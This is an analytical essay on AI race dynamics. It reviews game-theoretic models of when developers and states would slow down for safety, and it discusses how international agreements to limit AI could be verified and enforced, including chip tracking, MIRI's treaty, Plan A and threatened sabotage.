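A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests a milder form of the problem, in which progress after a slowdown might partly catch up with its old trend. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the final stage before it would be shorter. Suppose AGI is three years away, developers pause for one year, and they then make up half of the lost time. AGI arrives after three and a half years, but the last year's worth of progress takes only ten months. Safety researchers gain eight months early on and lose two at the end. They are worse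 off if a month at the end is worth more than four early ones, which is plausible if Bostrom and Amodei are right about how much researchers learn from the strongest models.

This is a good argument against a short early pause that doesn't limit the number of chips, but a weaker one against limiting chips early. Chips remain usable for years after companies install them, so a government that waits until AGI is close can stop the stock from growing but can't easily reduce it.

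## When restraint is rational: the game models

Whether a developer slows down, early or late, depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. The tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma show how to choose given the payoffs, but not where the payoffs come from. Several researchers have built models that derive the payoffs from quantities such as the size of the lead, the danger of rushing and the harm of losing. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the models can't predict what the United States and China will do, but they can show which changes would make restraint more attractive. The models differ on whether rivals are safer when they know each other's progress.

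### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

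A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

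s = μ / (e × n)

If this is above 1, the teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so they all take fewer precautions. More enmity has the same effect because it makes winning more valuable. A large μ makes the race safer, since a team can't make up for a big difference in skill by taking fewer precautions.

If every team knows the others' capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader with safety level s only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower stays out of the race if s is at most Δ/e. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level that keeps the follower out is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know they are close together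 have to take large risks to win.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous, and halving the enmity makes it safer. Ignorance is safest in every row, but in the bottom row, teams that know about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, having five teams instead of two lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

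This model doesn't justify the conclusion that AI developers should keep their progress secret, because in it the team with the best score always wins and teams choose their safety only once, so none can respond to a rival. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### Luck, laggards and beliefs

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also matters. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, but how much more likely depends on a number m, called decisiveness. When m is 6, for example, a state ahead by 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning, and one ahead by 0.5 has a 95% chance. If m is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so states are careful.

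Luck also changes the result about secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capabilities puts two states in more danger only if m is above about 6. At lower values, it makes them safer. Some states still discover that they are close and race harder, but others discover that they are far apart and compete less, and the second effect is larger. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead would decide. The last months before superintelligence may be such a race, but this seems much less likely for companies that compete for customers and keep overtaking one another.

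Their example of secrecy causing a race is the American missile programme of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and by 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But it kept building after that and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake can't explain the whole build-up.

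*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states learn over time, so a laggard can catch up and any state can wait until a technology is safer. A laggard usually waits if it is far behind or not very hostile, but a hostile laggard that is close enough to have a chance may use the technology before it is safe. In that case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors the danger is greatest when the teams are level. Helping China to catch up could therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two sides are and how far behind China is.

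Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the danger and can even increase it. Suppose that the most powerful version of a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, a weaker version has a 5% chance, and both states use the weaker one. If researchers cut the 30% to 15%, both states may switch to the powerful version, raising the risk from 5% to 15%. Any slowdown meant to give safety researchers more time could therefore end because their work makes a dangerous system look just safe enough to use.

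*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) focuses on what states believe. Two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risks. An extended version of the model adds gains from incremental progress and beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Both countries tend to accelerate if they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk of hurrying. If they think the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still accelerate.

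So two governments can both believe a race is too dangerous and still race if each doubts that the other believes it. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create the conditions for cooperation.

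### Four outcomes for two states

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing is as bad as a disaster when enmity is at its maximum. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than any defeat. In their model, a state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control of a superintelligence, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0, it doesn't matter who wins. With W = 1 and C = 1, a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a catastrophe, compared with winning safely, as in several of the earlier examples.

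Two more numbers decide who wins. The capability gap measures how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth, and σ measures uncertainty. If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ))

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of a 0.15 shift in the gap in its favor, but it faces a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

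Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing. A state should pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

These two conditions, applied to both states, lead to four possible outcomes. The table gives the values of C that produce each one when W is 1 and σ is 0.2:

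| Outcome | States are level | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 0.76 | C below 0.70 |
| Restraint depends on trust | 0.76 to 2.16 | never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | never | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Both pause | above 2.16 | above 1.57 |

When the states are level and C is between 0.76 and 2.16, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In the earlier accounting, this means a rival's safe victory is between about 32% and 57% as bad as a catastrophe. If losing is worse than that, both states race, and if it is less bad, both pause without needing to trust each other.

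A lead of 0.2 removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does once C is above 0.70. The difficulty is now the laggard. Take C = 1. The leader has a 73% chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| **Leader races** | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

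The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does. If the laggard pauses, racing would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 73% to 85%, which is not worth a 15% chance of ruin. The laggard does better to race whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 44%, and the laggard has less to lose. In equilibrium, therefore, the leader pauses and the laggard races, with a 6.6% chance of catastrophe.

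A bargain looks possible here, since racing leaves the laggard only 0.04 better off and the leader 0.23 worse off. If both states could credibly promise to leave the loser with at least 22% of the value of winning, W would fall to 0.78 and the laggard would pause too. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They find that it can sometimes be self-enforcing. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China would come too late for such a bargain, because China would have little left to give up once an American victory was certain.

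Less uncertainty makes restraint harder. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2 and the states are level, C must be at least 1.59 for trust to work and almost 9 for both to pause without it. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. But somebody always wins in their equations, so σ measures how much luck matters, and a high σ is much like a low m in the model of Emery-Xu and his co-authors. Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible might also make restraint more attractive, but the equations don't show this.

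The model is also less about a moratorium than the paper's title suggests. A state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does there is no danger, so the model's "pause" is closer to a very careful development programme than to a ban. In the model, states also lose none of AI's benefits by waiting. This is a good explanation of why a state might choose caution out of self-interest, but a moratorium that stopped everyone from building superintelligence for decades would have different payoffs.

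### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In these models of states, a race ends when somebody wins. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two companies that can see each other's actions and speed up or slow down at any time. The paper came out in the same month as Amodei's call for pacing and examines when profit-maximising companies would pace themselves without a government making them.

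Each company's capability A grows at a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. The capability frontier is the higher of the two companies' capabilities. Meanwhile safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g. Since g is below 1, a company that keeps racing eventually pulls ahead of the threshold. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate of λ a year, and would end both companies' profits forever. Until then, company i earns profits of

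exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_j is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if both advance equally.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold, and that λ is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) a year, and they are never in danger. A stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate r minus the growth rate, so

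value of joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race instead, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but may stop at any moment. The hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate:

value of joint racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year. Racing makes profits grow by 20% a year instead of 10%, so the companies should pace if the hazard takes away at least those ten points. With a discount rate of 30%, the values in years of current profit are:

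| Hazard per year | Joint pacing | Joint racing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.3 |

With these invented numbers, both companies would rather race when the hazard is 9% a year, although the chance of a disaster within ten years would be almost 60%. They would accept that risk because a disaster would cost them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted everyone else's losses.

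### When racing and pacing are both stable

Even if both companies would be better off pacing, they might not do it. Suppose a company is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows from speed 1 to speed g, it avoids the hazard λ until its rival catches up. But each year it does this, it gives up 1 − g units of capability, which lowers its later profits by about (1 − g)α. Slowing down while the rival races is therefore worth it only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example.

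This cutoff exceeds the lower one by (1 − g)β, or 0.15, which is the damage that the rival's extra progress does to the company's profits. A company avoids this damage if both slow down, but not if it slows down alone.

For constant hazards, the two cutoffs give three cases:

| Hazard per year in the example | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing, but not pacing |
| 10% to 25% | Racing and pacing |
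| Above 25% | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle case is again a trust dilemma. The companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race from then on if the other ever speeds up. The threat is credible because, once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone.

Above 25% this threat stops being credible, but the companies no longer need it. If one company slows down, the other becomes the leader, and the leader would rather hold the frontier at the threshold than risk a disaster. So a company can slow down first and rely on its rival's self-interest. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, though it holds only if the hazard is very high and both companies recognise that.

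The pacing strategy also requires the leader to give up its whole lead. The leader waits while the company behind races to catch up, and then both advance at speed g. That might be acceptable between two American companies, but Amodei wants democracies to slow down without losing their lead over China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the strategy would require the United States to let China catch up, which the American government has shown no sign of wanting.

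Companies that start late may no longer prefer pacing to racing. If the frontier is already above the safety threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and meanwhile their profits don't grow and the hazard continues. With a hazard of 20% and a discount rate of 30%, two level companies would wait if the frontier is less than about 0.8 units above the threshold. A racing company covers that distance in ten months, but safety research takes 1.6 years. If the frontier is further ahead, the companies prefer to race permanently, even though they would have paced had they started in time. The limit depends on the invented numbers, but one exists whenever pacing is better than racing at the threshold. This is a reason to start pacing before AI is very dangerous, rather than wait until the strongest models are available to study.

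Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by staying behind the threshold. With the same values of α and β, the cutoffs are:

| Speed of safety research, g | Pacing is an equilibrium above | Racing is an equilibrium below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% a year | 40% a year |
| 0.5 | 10% a year | 25% a year |
| 0.8 | 4% a year | 10% a year |

Money for safety research would thus make systems safer and companies more willing to wait. This seems to conflict with the finding by Stafford and his co-authors that safer technology can tempt rivals to take more risks. They assume that safety research makes the risky option less risky, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that it raises the level of capability that companies can reach without risk. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the research. A filter that stops half of all attacks reduces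 the risk of using a dangerous model, while a reliable way to prove that a model is safe would let companies use it without danger.

When the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and compare it with the same cutoffs. The discount rate now matters because much of the danger comes later in the race. Patient companies give that danger more weight, so they are more willing to pace.

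Cooperation between companies can also be unsafe. If each can respond to everything the other has done, some equilibria are more profitable than pacing. With a constant hazard of 15% and the other values above, both companies could earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. A government that allowed competitors to coordinate for safety would therefore have to check what they had agreed to do.

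### Hidden progress

In the game so far, each company sees its rival's progress immediately. In reality, companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it. During the lag, rivals can't see the model, and it brings neither profits nor danger.

The lag lets a company cheat by racing in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices, the company has a lead that the rival can't close. With g = 0.5, a year of secret racing puts the company half a unit ahead. If both then race forever, its profits are 16% higher than if both had started racing together. The threat of a race still deters cheating unless the lag is long enough for the lead to outweigh the added danger.

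The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. With the same values and a discount rate of 30%, it is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |

In this example, a six-month lag makes pacing impossible at a hazard of 11% but makes no difference at 12%. Below 10%, the companies would rather race no matter how open they are, and above 25%, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag. Hidden progress therefore matters most when companies are only just willing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or eliminate the lag by reporting on models before their release.

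Openness helps here, although it was dangerous in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, because the companies have time to act on what they learn. Companies that compete for years can use that knowledge to catch a cheat and respond, so each has a reason not to cheat. In the Armstrong model, the teams learn only how close the race is, and it is over before anyone could respond. Openness is therefore likely to help while the rivals still expect to have time to react. Near the end of a race that one of them could win for good, they might instead learn that they are almost level and decide to cut corners.

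### What the models leave out

The models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh have only two players. With more players, a single company that refused to pace itself could pull the frontier above the safety threshold, and a leader that slowed down would protect everyone only until its fastest follower passed it. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also assume that the race stops once someone builds a superintelligence, though the loser might still build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

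Most of the models also assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose two states are level in the model of Roussel and his co-authors, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, but one puts C at 3 and the other at 0.5. The first state pauses and the second races, whatever the other does. The racing state then wins 68% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If both put C at 3, the chance would be zero. A slowdown can therefore fail because just one government underestimates the danger. The players can also be wrong about who is ahead, as the United States was about Soviet missiles.

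Domestic politics could make restraint harder even if both governments judged the danger correctly. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, but note that an American party in power also has to think about the next presidential election. A president who wants good economic results before then may care little about dangers that build up over ten years. This impatience favours racing when the hazard grows over time. A president also can't guarantee that a successor will keep an agreement, which makes it riskier for the other side to accept one. But voters who fear AI could push a reluctant government towards restraint, and none of the models allows for that either.

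Finally, the people who decide may not bear the losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing is better for the companies than racing if the hazard is at least 10% a year. If a disaster destroyed only half of a company's future profits, perhaps because the government rescued it, that threshold would rise to 20%. If the company instead treated a disaster as ten times as bad as losing all its future profits, the threshold would fall to 1%. Laws that made companies pay for the harm they cause would lower the threshold, but only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe with no survivors.

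## Verifying and enforcing an agreement

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down if companies can hide their progress for long enough. States have the same problem, since neither the United States nor China would keep its AI weaker for years based only on the other's promise. Negotiators would have to limit things each side can check, and arms control gives some idea of what happens to the things they leave out.

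### What arms control left out

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test mostly shows up as a tremor, and seismologists at the time couldn't reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. Each superpower then carried out more tests underground than it had in total before the treaty.

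The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellite images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and both countries put more of them on each missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified, addressed the verification problem with a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several.

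Computer chips are comparable to missile launchers in arms control, and algorithms to warheads. If an agreement limits only chips, developers will put more effort into getting better results from each chip. A counting rule could help here too, with inspectors assuming that any large group of chips is training a dangerous model unless its owner shows otherwise.

### What inspectors could see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure the chips they know about do only permitted work.

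New chips are easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from a handful of factories to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible for now because it would be so large and complicated.

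Finding chips that already exist depends on how many of them are in one place. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip, and a data centre needs about a kilowatt for each one:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
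| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

A computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold of 10,000 chips is based on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also help, but a steady load of 10 MW could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine instead.

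These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 chips in one place, but they can't rule it out. States might also try unusual locations, such as the seabed. Teague (2026) points out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect a data centre there.

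Inspectors inside a data centre still have to find out what the chips are doing. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data, which inspectors could measure. But reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and learns from the results, is harder to distinguish from ordinary use because much of the computing consists of the model producing answers.

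*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check, after the fact, a developer's account of its work. Inspectors record the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered the data. If the inspectors later have doubts, the developer has to show that the work it declared matches the recorded hashes. The developer can therefore keep its secrets most of the time but can't falsify its account later. The method can't detect an undeclared data centre.

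According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware. Research is much harder to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers could discover a better algorithm without any activity that satellites could detect.

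### Three designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless methods improve greatly, and has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project instead proposes that the United States and China develop AI together at a controlled speed, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could restrain one another without a treaty through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to dominating the rest.

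| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research towards superintelligence | Where chips are and how capable new AI may be | Nothing in writing, but an attempt at dominance invites attack |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body and national intelligence agencies | American and Chinese auditors | Each state's intelligence agencies |
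| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure of chips or air strikes | Possible destruction of data centres within the other side's reach | Anything from spoiled training runs to destroyed data centres |
| How others find a secret project | Sales records, satellites, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections | Sales records and audits | Espionage |
| How it ends | When superintelligence would be safe to build | AI that people trust takes over some powers of government around 2040 | No planned end |

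### MIRI's treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, so developers had already passed this limit. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

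Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They propose limiting computing power instead, because inspectors can measure it.

Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so breaking the rules with fewer chips would be very slow. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after about four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today.

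The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way round them. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Inspectors would also read the code of every approved training run, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that none of this would reliably catch a small group working on a completely different kind of AI.

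A serious weakness of the treaty is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of suspicious sites on their own territory. Every such inspection requires the unanimous approval of an executive council, and these two countries would be its only members at first. If one vetoed an inspection, the other would probably take this as evidence of cheating, and the treaty would allow it to sabotage or bomb the suspected project without the council's permission. Other members would promise not to retaliate. So if either country cheats, the treaty ultimately depends on the same threats as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It does make those threats less likely to be needed, because inspectors would find many problems earlier and both sides would know what counts as a breach.

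A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large groups of chips. But a country that left because it wanted a superintelligence would have little reason to give up the chips it needed to build one. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could make leaving harder by installing switches that let the United States and China turn off each other's chips. Each would have to trust that the other wouldn't use the switches for blackmail and that hackers couldn't find them.

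### Plan A

Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can audit. Progress would continue under a joint limit on AI capabilities, which the two countries would raise as fast as they considered safe. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI systems at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use millions of these systems to work out how to align a superintelligence.

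Developers would have to publish their research. This would give companies less reason to fund it, since they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves, and would let outsiders check whether their models are safe. But a secret project could also use the published discoveries. In the discussion after the plan was announced, one critic said that researchers would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would rather make it a crime to spread such knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't keep an efficient algorithm from the American and Chinese governments if they had inspectors in each other's laboratories, and that each could then run it in secret.

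Publication might even speed up research, since many scientists want to publish and would be more willing to work for companies that let them. One commenter reports that one of the plan's authors has accepted that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulation. Regulators would have to tell dangerous improvements from harmless ones, in several countries and before competitors had copied them. Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than half, and thinks controlling chips and factories would be much easier.

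To make cheating dangerous, Plan A also places data centres where the other side can attack them. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and worries that this would encourage one side to strike first. If both sides' data centres are equally exposed, the side that strikes first can expect to lose its own soon afterwards, which deters it from striking. This deterrence fails if one side has secret chips. The chips might be unimportant while the official data centres were running, but after each side had destroyed the other's, the secret project would be the most powerful in the world.

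Alexander thinks the agreement would probably fall apart if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years, so he wants them to achieve what they need from it within a decade or two. Treaties often fail when relations get worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, less than three years after joining it. Technology would also make cheating easier every year. These risks are a good reason to plan for the agreement's end, but the deadline could be dangerous too. If alignment research took longer than expected, the two governments would have to choose between launching a system they didn't trust and relying on inspections that no longer worked.

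### Threatened sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a form of deterrence that doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the situation already resembles nuclear deterrence, because a state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect others to disable its project. Those rivals could covertly sabotage its training runs or physically destroy its data centres.

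The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage is useful only before the rival's AI becomes powerful enough to prevent it. The saboteur therefore has to know in time that the danger is near, and even the developer may not notice when it reaches AGI.

The two sides could also disagree about where the threshold is. Suppose China considers a nuclear war twice as bad as American domination and thinks an attack on American data centres would have a 10% chance of starting one. If the attack is sure to stop the project, China should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of leading to domination. Now suppose the United States wrongly believes that China puts the chance of war at 30%. It will expect no attack until China thinks the chance of domination is above 60%. If China's estimate is between 20%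 and 60%, China will attack even though the United States thinks it can safely continue.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to reduce this danger by having states say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and be open about what happens inside them. These are sensible precautions, but a developer that knows the threshold for escalation also knows how far it can go, and openness about data centres requires much of the verification that a treaty would need. States are also likely to exaggerate what they would be willing to do.

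Sabotage may only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued. Bombing a data centre does not destroy a trained model if the developer has copied it elsewhere. If each attack delays a project by a few months, the attacker has to keep attacking, and each attack risks starting a war. The threat of sabotage could still persuade states to negotiate, but on its own it gives them a reason to hide and defend their data centres, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

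### How long would a secret project need?

Suppose the leading developer had 2 million H100-equivalents before an agreement, and could have trained a superintelligence by using all of them for a year with its existing algorithms. A secret project with 1% of that amount, or 20,000 hidden chips, would need 100 years to do the same with those algorithms.

If algorithms improve, the project will finish sooner by waiting before it begins to train. Let N be the number of years that training would take with the original algorithms, here 100, and let g be the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. If the project waits s years, training takes N/gˢ years, so it finishes after s + N/gˢ years. With the best choice of s, the total is

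T = (1 + ln(N × ln g)) / ln g

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years needed with 1% of the chips | Years needed with 0.1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 times | 34 | 58 |
| 1.5 times | 11.6 | 17.3 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.8 |

At the recent rate of about three times a year, the project waits 4.3 years and then trains for 11 months. Finding nine tenths of its chips would delay it by only about two years. Slowing the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times would delay it by more than six. This is a strong argument for restricting research as well as chips. (The last column also applies to a project with 1% of the chips if superintelligence requires ten times as much computing power as assumed.)

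The AI Futures Project, which uses a more detailed model, expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and a secret project with the other 1.5% to need more than a decade to build superintelligence, according to Astral Codex Ten. For a project with 1.5% of the leader's chips, the formula gives a little over ten years if efficiency grows 1.5 times a year, but less than five if it grows 3 times. Plan A therefore has to slow algorithmic progress considerably for the estimate to be plausible, unless superintelligence needs much more computing power than I have assumed.

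The formula leaves out several things that would slow a secret project. The project would need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and it would have to recruit researchers without anyone noticing. Intelligence agencies are also more likely to find a project that takes longer. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they have a 42% chance of doing so within 5.2 years and a 71% chance within 11.6.

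Other omissions make the estimates too reassuring. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A secret project could also start from a stolen or published model, and it might have far more than 1% of the leader's chips. If one country had secretly collected all of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for, it would have half as many as the leader in the example. At the recent rate of progress, it would need less than two years. This is very unlikely, since those chips probably have many owners, but it shows why an accurate count at the start is so important.

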